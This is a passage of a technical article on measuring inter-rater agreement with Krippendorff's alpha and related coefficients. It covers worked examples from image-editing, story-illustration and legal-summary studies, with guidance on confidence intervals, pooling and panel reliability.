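The ordinal distance between scores of 4 and 5 is 4 + 4 − (4 + 4)/2 = 4, or 16 when squared. Between 1 and 2, it is 2 + 3 − (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5, or 6.25 when squared. The distance from 4 to 5 is larger because more of the ratings are at that end of the scale, so an edit that moves from 4 to 5 passes more of the others in rank.

With 15 ratings, n − 1 is 14, and the three versions give very different results:

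| Version | Observed sum | Expected sum | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 5 | 88 | 1 − 14 × 5/88 = 0.20 |
| Ordinal | 53.5 | 4,005 | 1 − 14 × 53.5/4,005 = 0.81 |
| Interval | 5 | 440 | 1 − 14 × 5/440 = 0.84 |

Nominal alpha is lower than interval alpha because of the near misses. Two raters gave the same edit different scores 67% of the time, not much less than the 84% expected by chance, so nominal alpha is low. But the average squared difference between their scores was only 0.67, compared with 4.19 for two ratings drawn at random from the table, so interval alpha is high.

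Larger disagreements lower ordinal and interval alpha but not nominal alpha. Suppose the scores were instead (4,4,2), (2,2,5), (1,5,1), (3,1,3) and (2,4,4). This is the same table with the scores relabelled, so nominal alpha is still 0.20, but ordinal alpha falls to −0.23 and interval alpha to −0.25.

Finer scales tend to widen the gap between nominal and ordinal alpha because exact matches become rare. Zapf and colleagues had four pathologists assess 50 breast cancer biopsies. On one measurement with ten levels, all four chose the same level for only 10% of the biopsies. Nominal alpha was 0.20 and ordinal alpha was 0.81.

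#### Which version to use

All three versions give the same result for yes/no questions and choices between two models, because any two differing answers are the same distance apart and that distance cancels out. Nominal alpha is also right for categories with no order, such as the type of flaw in an image.

The appropriate versions of alpha for ratings are ordinal and interval. Ordinal alpha assumes only that higher ratings are better, while interval alpha also assumes that the steps between ratings are equal. Researchers who average their ratings already make that second assumption, so interval alpha matches their analysis better. Reporting both is easy, and a large difference between them is a reason to look at how raters used the scale.

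Pairwise preferences with ties have a natural order: A is better, tie, B is better. Nominal alpha penalizes a disagreement between a vote for A and a tie as much as one between a vote for A and a vote for B. Ordinal alpha penalizes the disagreement with a tie less. An "unsure" answer has no place in that order, so researchers should treat it as missing and report how often it occurred.

Even "ordinal alpha" can be calculated in different ways. Krippendorff's rank distances depend on how often raters used each score, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 may count for more in one study than in another. In *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, Gwet (2015) objects that such weights are hard to interpret and proposes fixed ones, which would give 0.77 for the five edits instead of 0.81. In *krippendorffsalpha*, which describes a package for the statistics software R, Hughes (2021) lists the squared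 difference between scores for ordinal data, which would give 0.84. A paper should therefore name the distance function or the software as well as the version of alpha.

### Checking the software

Krippendorff gives a small example useful for testing software. Four observers assign values from 1 to 5 to 12 items, with some values missing. Item by item, the values are 111, 2232, 3333, 3333, 2222, 1234, 4444, 1121, 2222, 555, 11 and 3. The last item has only one value, so it is excluded, leaving 40 values. The correct results are 0.743 for nominal alpha, 0.815 for ordinal and 0.849 for interval.

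The nominal result is easy to check by hand. The off-diagonal entries, counted once, add up to 4, and the products n(c) n(k) add up to 608, so alpha is 1 − 39 × 4/608 = 0.743.

Half of the disagreement comes from the sixth item, to which the four observers gave four different values. Hughes found that leaving it out raises nominal alpha from 0.74 to 0.86. In an image study, the items that most affect alpha are worth checking. Disagreement on them may come from an ambiguous instruction or a file that didn't load for some raters. Removing items just because they lower alpha would be as misleading as removing raters for that reason.

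Software can miscalculate alpha. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) introduced a free web page that calculates alpha from an uploaded table. *Comment on "K-Alpha Calculator"* (Abdullah, Munir and colleagues, 2026) reported that version 2.0 used the wrong distance for ratio data (measurements with a true zero) when the lowest value was not 1. For one dataset, it returned 0.655 instead of 0.802. The error did not affect nominal, ordinal or interval alpha, and the developers corrected it in version 2.1 in August 2026.

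### Three coefficients for the same images

*SANEval* (2026) shows how much the choice of coefficient matters in a real image study. It is a benchmark of whether image generators follow prompts that specify colours, shapes, textures, numbers of objects or their positions. To compare its automatic scores with human judgement, Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues had four experts independently rate 500 images from 1 to 5, with 100 images for each type of prompt. They reported ordinal alpha, nominal alpha and the intraclass correlation, a coefficient for numerical scores:

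| Prompt type | Nominal alpha | Ordinal alpha | Intraclass correlation, single rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0.550 | 0.830 | 0.897 |
| Numbers | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.922 |
| Colours | 0.489 | 0.756 | 0.834 |
| Shapes | 0.603 | 0.880 | 0.881 |
| Textures | 0.605 | 0.856 | 0.908 |
| All images | 0.585 | 0.848 | 0.890 |

For the same 2,000 ratings, the nominal alpha of 0.585 would usually count as moderate agreement, while the ordinal alpha of 0.848 would count as high. The experts often gave the same image different scores, but these differences were mostly small compared with the differences between images. Ordinal alpha is the better summary here because the scores have an order.

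The choice of coefficient matters less for comparing the prompt types, because agreement was highest for numbers and lowest for colours on all three measures. Counting objects leaves little room for interpretation, but people may disagree about where blue ends and turquoise begins.

The intraclass correlation is a little higher than ordinal alpha overall, probably because ordinal alpha uses rank distance, which gives more weight to disagreements in a crowded part of the scale. The average rating was 3.9, so many ratings were probably near the top of the scale.

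Pramanik and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.970 for the mean of the four ratings. This measures the reliability of the panel, so it is not comparable with alpha, which describes a single rater.

#### Pooling images

Researchers must also decide whether to calculate one alpha for all images or separate ones for each model, criterion or type of prompt. The overall alpha is not the average of the separate ones. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) attributes this to expected disagreement, which depends on the mix of answers in the data.

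Pooling edits from different models can greatly increase alpha. Suppose, as an extreme case, that raters give a good model's edits 4 or 5 at random and a bad model's edits 1 or 2 at random. Within each model, alpha is zero because raters cannot tell one edit from another. If researchers pool equal numbers of edits from both models, the average squared difference is 0.5 between two ratings of the same edit and about 5 between two ratings drawn at random, so interval alpha is about 0.90.

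Both results are correct because the raters can reliably tell the good model from the bad one, but cannot tell which of the good model's edits are best. A pooled alpha can therefore be high because the study included one very weak model, even if raters can't separate the strongest two. Researchers should report what they pooled and give alpha for the images that matter most to their conclusion.

In *SANEval*, pooling made little difference because the average ratings were similar for all five prompt types. Ordinal alpha averages 0.842 across the types and is 0.848 for all images together. Agrawal and colleagues averaged over models and criteria to get their alpha of 0.58 for hard edits, so pooling the same ratings could give a higher or lower figure.

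Pooling ratings across criteria can also inflate alpha. A study that puts instruction-following and visual-quality ratings in one table could get a high alpha just because edits score better on one criterion than on the other.

### Related coefficients

Alpha is one of a family of coefficients that correct for chance agreement in slightly different ways. Several of them give almost the same result on complete data.

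#### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two particular raters as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). It calculates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each answer, whereas alpha uses the combined answers of all raters.

Suppose two people compare 100 pairs of edits and agree on 60. If each of them chooses model A half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa and alpha are both 0.20. Now suppose they still agree on 60 pairs, but one chooses A 70 times and the other only 30. Alpha stays at 0.20, but chance agreement for kappa falls to 42%, so kappa rises to 0.31.

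Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, regard it as a flaw that Cohen's kappa rewards raters for having different habits. Cohen reasoned that such raters would agree less often by chance. That makes sense for two fixed raters, but in most image studies the raters stand in for a larger pool, and a tendency to favour one model is one of the differences the study needs to measure.

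The weighted kappa that Ventura and colleagues used for abstract edits is closer to interval alpha than to nominal alpha, because it and interval alpha both use squared distances.

#### Fleiss' kappa

Fleiss' kappa works for more than two raters and, like alpha, bases chance agreement on everyone's combined answers. It ignores the order of the scores, so it corresponds to nominal alpha. The only difference on complete data is that alpha includes a correction for small samples:

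α = K + (1 − K) / n

Here K is Fleiss' kappa and n is the total number of answers. For the six votes on models A and B, Fleiss' kappa is 0.30 and alpha is 0.34. With 300 answers, the two would differ by less than 0.004. In the simulations by Zapf and colleagues, which had at least 50 items, the true values of kappa and alpha differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

When some ratings are missing, Fleiss' kappa can be higher than alpha, and the difference can be larger than with complete ratings. For Krippendorff's 12-item example, Gwet calculated 0.761 for a version of Fleiss' kappa that allows missing ratings, compared with 0.743 for alpha. That version gives every item equal weight when measuring agreement, while alpha gives more weight to items with more ratings.

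#### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between items. Hughes shows that interval alpha estimates this share under a simple model, in which each score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item and a random error:

α = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

Alpha measures the reliability of a single rater. For the five edits scored from 1 to 5, the average variance among ratings of the same edit is 0.33 and the variance of all 15 ratings is 2.10. Interval alpha is 1 − 0.33/2.10 = 0.84. The usual formula for the intraclass correlation corrects for the small number of edits differently and gives 0.86. With hundreds of images, the two values would be nearly identical.

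Some types of intraclass correlation leave out differences in strictness between raters. The type used in *SANEval* counts these differences as disagreement, as alpha does. A paper should state which type it used and whether the figure is for one rater or the mean of a panel.

Cronbach's alpha is a different coefficient that measures whether raters' scores rise and fall together. If one rater gives four edits 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, Cronbach's alpha is 1, while Krippendorff's interval alpha is 0.71. Hayes and Krippendorff consider Cronbach's alpha suitable for assessing the reliability of an average but not for assessing agreement. Researchers should specify which coefficient they report, since "alpha" alone could refer to either.

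### Confidence intervals

Another set of images would have given a different alpha, so the coefficient needs a confidence interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study with new images:

1. Draw items at random from the study, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some items will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the ratings of each item together, and calculate alpha for the new sample.
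3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results as the 95% interval.

Alpha for the six pairs of edits is 0.34, with an interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. Six items are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but too few to show whether the raters agree.

The width depends mainly on the number of items. For three raters who choose each of two models about equally often, there is a simple approximation. If q is the share of items on which the panel is split, alpha is about 1 − 4q/3, and the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × (4/3) × √(q(1 − q)/N) either side, where N is the number of items. An alpha of 0.50 corresponds to a split on 37.5% of items:

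| Items | Approximate 95% interval for an alpha of 0.50 |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.37 to 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| 500 | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

With 50 items, an alpha of 0.50 is compatible with anything from fairly weak to fairly strong agreement, so a difference between 0.45 in one such study and 0.55 in another could easily be due to chance.

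Ratings can give narrower intervals than votes because they contain more information. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a study of automatic judges based on language models, reports an alpha of 0.571 for people's grades on a 0-to-4 scale, with an interval of 0.535 to 0.604. Fleiss' kappa for their choices between two answers was 0.421, with a wider interval of 0.335 to 0.505.

#### What the software resamples

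Some widely used software produces confidence intervals that are too narrow. Krippendorff's recommended procedure draws individual pairs of ratings instead of whole items, as if every pair were independent. But when three people judge one image, each person's answer appears in two of the three pairs, and a confusing image can make all three pairs disagree.

A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of studies. In simulations, Hughes found that intervals from Krippendorff's procedure did so in only 74% of cases, and Zapf and colleagues found a median of 60%. Intervals from resampling whole items contained the true value close to 95% of the time in both sets of simulations, although Zapf and colleagues found somewhat lower rates with small samples or only three raters.

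The difference is noticeable in the example Hayes and Krippendorff use to demonstrate their software. Five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles about a political candidate on a four-point scale, with some ratings missing. Ordinal alpha was 0.760, and their procedure gave a confidence interval of 0.708 to 0.808. Interval alpha was almost identical, at 0.757, but a standard approximation that treats whole articles as the sampled units gives it a confidence interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.85, almost twice as wide.

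Bootstrap results also vary slightly from run to run. When Abdullah and colleagues analysed the same 86 items twice with the web calculator, the lower limit was 0.231 the first time and 0.270 the second. Fixing the random seed makes the result reproducible, and using more bootstrap samples makes it more stable. Hayes and Krippendorff found little benefit in using more than about 10,000.

If a study includes several edits of the same photograph, the edits are not independent either. A cluttered street scene may be hard to judge whichever model edited it. The bootstrap should resample source photographs and keep all the edits of each one together.

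#### Allowing for different raters

Resampling items shows how alpha might change with other images but the same raters. That is enough for measuring how well these particular people agreed. If they represent a larger pool, the interval should also allow for the choice of raters. For Krippendorff's 12-item example, Gwet calculated an interval of 0.42 to 1 for new items only, and 0.31 to 1 for new items and new raters.

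One way to include this uncertainty is a two-way bootstrap, which resamples both raters and items. Resampling can draw the same rater more than once, and the copies agree perfectly, which pushes alpha up, so the calculation has to leave out comparisons between them. Gwet instead used the jackknife, which recalculates the coefficient with one rater left out at a time and estimates the uncertainty from how much the results vary.

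Leaving out one rater at a time is also a quick way to check whether any single person has a large effect on alpha. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581 whichever rater was left out. The check is much less informative when a study has only three raters in total, because each result then depends on just two people.

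## Interpreting an alpha value

Researchers usually judge an alpha value by comparing it with a fixed threshold or a table of labels. A value between 0.4 and 0.6 is acceptable under one of the two best-known conventions and unacceptable under the other.

### Thresholds and labels

In his textbook on content analysis, Krippendorff recommends relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.800. He allows tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.800, and rejects data with a lower alpha.

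The label "moderate" comes from the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who named ranges of kappa in 1977. They called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Researchers now use the same labels for alpha. An alpha of 0.55 is therefore moderate agreement on this scale, but the data would be too unreliable to use under stricter standards.

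Content analysts have good reasons to be strict about alpha. Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement in a text-coding program, explains that several people code a sample independently, and their agreement indicates how reproducible the whole body of data is. In many projects, only one person then codes each remaining text, so that person's mistakes directly affect the results. Krippendorff's textbook also bases the cut-off on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be, so a high-stakes study may need an alpha above 0.800.

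Landis and Koch only wanted consistent wording for discussing an example in which neurologists had diagnosed patients with multiple sclerosis, and they acknowledged that their divisions were arbitrary.

Neither convention was developed for ranking models. The reliability of a ranking depends on how far apart the models are, how many images the study includes and how many people judge each image, and the cut-offs don't account for any of these. An average over hundreds of images can be precise even when single ratings are noisy, and a comparison can have a clear winner even when alpha is zero. But with only 20 images, the order of two similar models may be uncertain even when alpha is 0.85.

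Interval alpha estimates the share of the variance that comes from the items, so each threshold corresponds to a ratio of signal to noise. At an alpha of 0.800, real differences between items have four times the variance of the raters' errors, and at 0.667 they have twice the variance. At 0.5 the two are equal. One word for the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6 is too broad, because there is 1.5 times as much noise as signal at 0.4 and 1.5 times as much signal as noise at 0.6.

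The choice of convention greatly affects how reliable a study's ratings sound. *ImagenHub* (Ku, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested about 30 image generators and editors, most of them from 2022 and 2023. Three raters scored each output 0, 0.5 or 1 on following the instructions and on visual quality, and the overall score was the square root of the two scores multiplied together. The abstract calls agreement "high" because alpha for the overall score was above 0.4 for 76% of models.

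The full results contain 32 alphas, since a few models appear in more than one task:

| Alpha | Landis and Koch's label | Krippendorff's advice | Results from Ku and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | Rely on the data | 1 |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Tentative conclusions from 0.667 up | 7 (5 of them at 0.67 or above) |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Reject | 15 |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Reject | 7 |
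| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Reject | 2 |

Landis and Koch would call the agreement in the largest group of alpha values moderate, and Krippendorff would reject 26 of the 32 values. Neither convention supports calling a value just above 0.4 "high".

As in *SANEval*, the label also depends on the coefficient: for an editor called MagicBrush, Fleiss' kappa was 0.44 and alpha was 0.67.

### Alpha depends on the items as well as the raters

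Equally careful raters will get a lower alpha on images that are more alike, so a low alpha does not necessarily mean the raters were careless.

Alpha falls when the images' true scores vary less, even if the raters are just as accurate. For example, if raters' errors on a five-point scale have a variance of 0.5, two people scoring the same image typically differ by about one point. For these raters, alpha is 0.80 when the variance of the true scores is 2, 0.67 when it is 1, 0.50 when it is 0.5, and 0.33 when it is 0.25.

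This makes it possible to estimate what would happen to alpha with a different set of images. If the item variance changes by a factor r and the raters' errors stay the same, the new value is:

α′ = rα / (rα + 1 − α)

Halving the standard deviation of the true scores cuts their variance to a quarter, so an alpha of 0.80 would fall to 0.50. Alpha is likely to drop in a similar way when a benchmark keeps only difficult, closely matched outputs.

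Meng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LogiStory*, provide a real example of how much the choice of items matters. They asked 30 people to judge sequences of pictures that illustrate a story, with at least five people judging each sequence. They calculated alpha for eight methods of making the pictures, then again for four of those methods:

| Criterion | Eight methods | Four methods |
|---|---|---|
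| Consistent characters and objects | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Cause and effect | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Readability of the story | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Aesthetic appeal | 0.60 | 0.86 |

A smaller analysis, with no new ratings, raised alpha for aesthetic appeal from a value Krippendorff would reject to one he would rely on. Meng and colleagues suggest that the original value was low because some methods, such as ConsiStory and StoryDiffusion, produced similar-looking images. The smaller analysis included StoryDiffusion but not ConsiStory.

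That explanation is probably incomplete. The four remaining methods had average appeal scores of 2.6, 2.8, 3.0 and 4.2, while the averages in the full comparison ranged from 2.4 to 4.6. This narrower range would by itself lower alpha, so something else must have raised it, such as less disagreement about the remaining sequences. Researchers who run this kind of check should choose the subset in advance, because there are 70 ways to pick four methods out of eight and some will raise alpha by luck.

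Sometimes outputs are too similar for human rankings to be worthwhile. In *PROVE*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) studied software that removes objects from images and videos. They had 20 participants rank the results of four models for overall removal quality. But people find it hard to rank subtle flickering reliably, so the researchers tested their measure of frame-to-frame stability without human rankings. They damaged good results by dropping or replacing more and more frames, then checked whether the measure got steadily worse. The damaged items had a known order and as much spread as the researchers wanted, although the damage may not resemble the flaws that real models produce.

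Some collections of images may also be harder for people to rank than others. Their study compared the participants' rankings with 12 automatic metrics, including a new one. The nine metrics that measured more than how well the background was preserved all matched the participants least well on the same set of photographs, RORD-Val. The new metric's rank correlation with the participants was 0.31 on RORD-Val and 0.76 on a set of difficult videos. One possible reason is that the four models' results on RORD-Val were so close that people ranked them inconsistently. The metrics could also have shared a weakness on those photographs. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how well the participants agreed with one another on each dataset.

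#### Adding raters

Alpha describes the reliability of a single rater, so it should not rise or fall systematically as a panel grows. Ku and colleagues had ten people rate 15 images from the generator Midjourney and found an alpha of about 0.70 with three raters and 0.64 with ten. But they took the drop to mean that the average score becomes slightly less reliable as more raters join, and used this to justify panels of three.

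An average of ten ratings is normally more reliable than an average of three from the same pool. The fall in alpha probably reflects which raters happened to join, and a difference of 0.06 is too small to interpret with only 15 images. The choice of images and raters made a bigger difference, as alpha for Midjourney was 0.51 on the full set of 197 prompts.

### Good and bad models in one calculation

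In the earlier example of a good and a bad model, pooling raised alpha from zero to about 0.90. The size of the effect depends on three variances. If B is the variance between the models' average scores, W is the variance of true quality within a model and E is the error variance, then:

α (all models together) = (B + W) / (B + W + E)

α (within one model) = W / (W + E)

The first value is higher whenever the models differ in average quality, provided that W and E are similar for all of them.

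One very weak model can raise the pooled alpha considerably. If four equally good editors have a within-model variance of 0.4 and an error variance of 0.6, alpha is 0.40 whether or not the researchers pool them. Adding a fifth editor whose edits score three points lower on average raises the between-model variance, B, from 0 to 3² × 1/5 × 4/5 = 1.44, and the pooled alpha rises to 0.75.

Pooling also makes it hard to compare alphas between studies. Ku and colleagues calculated alpha separately for each model and got a median of 0.51. Meng and colleagues pooled eight methods, some much weaker than others, and got values between 0.60 and 0.82. Meng's raters may have been more consistent, but pooling alone could produce a difference of this size.

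Researchers need the alpha within each model if they want to choose a model's best images, find the prompts it handles poorly or train an automatic judge on individual scores. To learn whether raters can tell apart outputs from the leading models, they should recalculate alpha without the weak models.

### When almost everyone gives the same answer

Alpha can be close to zero even when raters nearly always agree. This happens when one answer is so common that expected disagreement is tiny, so a few mismatches are enough to equal it.

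Suppose two people check 100 edits for whether the model left the background alone. Both say "yes" to 94, and each says "no" to a different three of the remaining six. They agree on 94% of edits, but alpha is −0.03. Only six of the 200 answers are "no", so expected disagreement is 2 × 6 × 194 / (200 × 199) = 0.058, slightly below the observed disagreement of 0.060.

If the edits had been more varied and the two people had agreed on 47 successes and 47 failures, they would still have matched on 94% of edits, but alpha would have been 0.88.

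Alpha is also very unstable when answers are this one-sided. If two answers in the first case changed, so that both people said "no" to two of the edits that had split them, agreement would rise only from 94% to 96%, but alpha would jump from −0.03 to 0.48.

A study of automatic judges provides an even more extreme case. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had language models judge 300 chatbot answers in six languages, then measured how consistent each judge was across languages. On whether the chatbot had refused to help, Command-A gave matching answers 99.89% of the time and had an alpha of 0.00, while Gemini matched 99.88% of the time and had an alpha of 0.86.

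Command-A appears to have given one stray answer among 1,800, which would produce exactly its figures. Gemini's figures would fit if it had also marked one chatbot answer as a refusal in all six languages. That one consistently judged item would then account for the entire difference between alphas of 0.00 and 0.86.

#### Editors that nearly always fail

One-sided scores probably explain some of the lowest values in *ImagenHub*. These are the results for the eight editors that worked from text instructions:

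| Editor | Average overall score (0 to 1) | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| MagicBrush | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| CycleDiffusion | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| SDEdit | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Text2Live | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Pix2PixZero | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| DiffEdit | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The four editors with the lowest scores also have the lowest alphas. Raters gave nearly all of these editors' edits an overall score of zero. Text2Live, for example, often returned the original picture unchanged. The raters agreed that these editors had failed, and the low alphas come from the few edits that at least one rater scored higher.

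But a low average score can also come with a high alpha. In a different task, combining two given subjects in one picture, the method TextualInversion had an average score of 0.05 and an alpha of 0.77. It must have had a few successes that the raters mostly agreed on. When nearly all the answers are the same, alpha depends on a handful of items, so it can be high or low.

High scores can cause the same problem as low ones. DALL-E 3 had the best overall score in the study, 0.76, and an alpha of only 0.34. But the raters also seem to have differed in how strictly they judged it. The standard deviation of its visual-quality score was 0.14, more than twice that of any other text-to-image model.

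#### A kappa of −0.11

*From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem with legal texts. Two tax-law experts rated a language model's summaries of 28 legal issues from Italian court judgments. On form, which covers readability and correct language, the experts gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point on a five-point scale, but Cohen's kappa was −0.11.

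The published figures are enough to work out the scores. One expert gave a 4 to four summaries, and the other gave a 4 to two different ones. All other scores were 5. The experts therefore agreed on 22 of 28 summaries, or 78.6%. With so many 5s, they would have agreed on 80.6% by chance, so kappa is slightly negative. Krippendorff's alpha would be −0.10.

Piccioli and colleagues therefore based their conclusions on AC2, a coefficient that Gwet designed to stay stable when one answer dominates. AC2 was 0.98 for the form of the summaries.

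### Gwet's coefficient and the replies to it

The dispute is about how to calculate chance agreement, and *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) summarises both sides. Gwet objects that kappa's calculation treats every answer as if the rater had picked it at random, which is plainly untrue of people looking at the items. He assumes instead that chance agreement can occur only when someone guesses, and he takes a strong concentration of answers in one category as a sign that raters seldom guessed.

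His basic coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently:

chance agreement = Σ π(1 − π) / (q − 1)

Here π is the share of all answers in a category, q is the number of categories, and the sum is over all categories. AC2 is a version that gives partial credit for near misses.

For a yes/no question, chance agreement in AC1 is 2π(1 − π), which equals alpha's expected *disagreement* apart from a small-sample correction. In the example with 94% agreement about backgrounds, chance agreement is about 0.94 for alpha and 0.06 for AC1, so alpha is −0.03 and AC1 is 0.94.

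The gap is just as wide for the legal summaries, where kappa is −0.11 and AC2 is 0.98. With quadratic weights, a one-point difference on a five-point scale counts as 15/16 of an agreement, so weighted agreement is 0.987 for both coefficients. The whole gap comes from chance agreement, which is 0.988 for kappa and 0.179 for AC2.

Gwet is right that a kappa or alpha near zero does not prove that raters disagreed. The two experts hardly disagreed at all. But his coefficient, AC1, has a serious weakness, which is that it can be high even when raters ignore the images. If two people click "yes" on a random 95% of images without looking at them, they agree 90.5% of the time and their AC1 is about 0.90. Their alpha is zero, as it should be.

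AC2 can also make it hard to see where agreement is weak. These are four of the nine aspects that the legal experts rated:

| Aspect | Same score | Kappa, quadratic weights | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How general the statement of the issue is | 64.3% | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Legal language of the issue | 89.3% | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Form of the summary | 78.6% | −0.11 | 0.98 |
| Statement of the outcome | 100% | Undefined | 1.00 |

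All nine AC2 values were between 0.93 and 1.00, even though the experts gave different scores to more than a third of the statements in the first row. Kappa varied far more, but that variation only partly reflected differences in agreement. The first row has the second-highest kappa that could be calculated, mainly because the experts used more of the scale there.

Krippendorff defends alpha by arguing that data without variation contain no evidence of reliability. If all the answers are "yes", the raters may have recognised that every edit was good or clicked "yes" out of habit, and the answers look the same either way. Expected disagreement is then zero, so alpha is undefined, as kappa was for the last row of the table. Krippendorff therefore asks researchers to test reliability on a sample that represents the full diversity of what they are studying.

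In 2002, the psychiatric statistician Helena Kraemer and her colleagues similarly wrote that it is very difficult to achieve high reliability "in a very homogeneous population" (quoted in Moons and Vandervieren). On this view, a low coefficient accurately reflects a set of items that barely differ.

For ranking individual outputs, Krippendorff and Kraemer have the better argument. If two editors almost always get a 5, the ratings contain little information about which edits are better, even if the raters agree often and AC2 is high. But neither argument shows that the raters were careless, so a low alpha on one-sided answers isn't enough reason to discard data or replace raters.

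Some studies ask a different question, such as whether an editor is good enough to use. For these studies, a very high pass rate is the result that matters, and it helps to know how often raters agreed on it. AC1 adds little to percent agreement in such cases. The two were 0.94 and 94% in the background example, and 0.90 and 90.5% for the people who weren't looking.

A better solution is to test whether the raters notice failures. Ku and colleagues chose 10 to 20 outputs per task with obvious scores, rated them themselves, and rejected workers who did badly on them. If raters reliably catch an altered station wall that researchers have planted, their "yes" to the other edits is more believable. Researchers should leave the planted items out of the main alpha, because obvious failures raise alpha just as a very weak model does.

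### What to report beside alpha

No single coefficient shows whether raters disagreed, whether the items were alike, or whether one answer dominated. A short table can show all of this. Here is an invented study in which three people said whether each edit had left the background alone, with 200 edits from each of two models:

| Edits | "Yes" answers | Percent agreement | Alpha | Approximate 95% interval |
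|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 94% | 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.53 |
| Model B | 51% | 86% | 0.72 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| Both | 73% | 90% | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.81 |

Raters agreed more often about model A, which nearly always preserved the background, but its alpha is low and imprecise because there were so few failures for them to agree on. Someone who saw only the alpha for each model would wrongly think that raters had more trouble with model A, while someone who saw only the last row would think that agreement was substantial for both models.

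Reports of percent agreement need to include the distribution of answers. For a five-point scale, this is the share of ratings at each score, ideally for each model. The share of rater pairs within one point of each other is also useful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues consider ratings consistent only when percent agreement and alpha are both high. That rule is sensible for claiming that raters can tell items apart, but it would be too strict for model A if the only claim were that the model usually preserves the background.

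The interval matters most when a study applies a threshold. Model B's alpha of 0.72 is above Krippendorff's lower cut-off of 0.667, but part of its interval is below that cut-off. Model A's interval runs from slight to moderate agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, so any single label would be misleading.

Researchers should also give these figures separately for each criterion. If a table of every combination of model and criterion is too long for the main text, it can go in an appendix, and the main text can give the values for the models and criteria behind the headline claim. Publishing the individual ratings, with anonymous rater and item numbers, lets readers calculate any missing figures.

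## How far to trust a panel's combined verdict

Alpha describes the reliability of a single rater, but most studies average the panel's ratings or take a majority vote, and the combined answer is usually more reliable than an individual's. A panel with an alpha of 0.40 can therefore reach a trustworthy verdict. It can also reach one that the next panel would often reverse, or one that every panel would repeat even though it is wrong.

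### Averaging ratings

Averaging the ratings of k people leaves the real differences between items unchanged but divides the error variance by k, if the raters' errors are independent. At an alpha of 0.40, differences between items account for 0.40 of the variance and errors for 0.60. With three raters, the error variance falls to 0.20, so the reliability of the average is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20) = 0.67.

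The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910:

panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the single-rater reliability and k is the number of raters on the panel. The formula comes from educational testing. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that it predicts how reliable an exam becomes when it is made k times as long with equivalent questions. Applied to a panel, the formula predicts how closely the panel's average scores would correlate with those of another panel of the same size.

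| Single-rater reliability | Raters on the panel | Panel reliability | Raters needed to reach 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 3 | 0.54 | 11 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 0.67 | 6 |
| 0.58 | 5 | 0.87 | 3 |

Ventura and colleagues found agreement of 0.28 on image quality. This is a kappa with squared weights, which is nearly the same as an intraclass correlation, so the formula applies. Even with three scores averaged, almost half of the variation between edits would be noise.

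The 0.58 figure comes from Agrawal and colleagues, but 0.87 is slightly too high for their study because their filter removed 10 to 17% of the ratings. That left an average of between four and five ratings per edit, which lowers the estimate to about 0.86. Even with a reliable average, an edit might pass with one panel and fail with the next if the whole rater pool's average for it would be close to the pass mark of 4.5.

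### Measuring panel reliability

In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue that researchers who use averaged ratings should report the reliability of the average. Many report only the agreement between individual raters, which understates the quality of the averaged data they use.

Wong and Paritosh measured the reliability of averaged ratings using WordSim-353, a benchmark of 353 word pairs that 13 people rated for similarity in meaning. Software developers who use the benchmark compare their systems only with the average of the 13 ratings. Wong and Paritosh repeated the rating process twice, collecting 13 new judgements per pair each time. They drew k ratings per pair from each replication, averaged them, and calculated alpha between the two sets of averages. Alpha was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13.

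Repeating a study is the most direct method, and it works for any kind of answer, but few researchers can afford it. Wong and Paritosh compared it with two methods that need only the original data:

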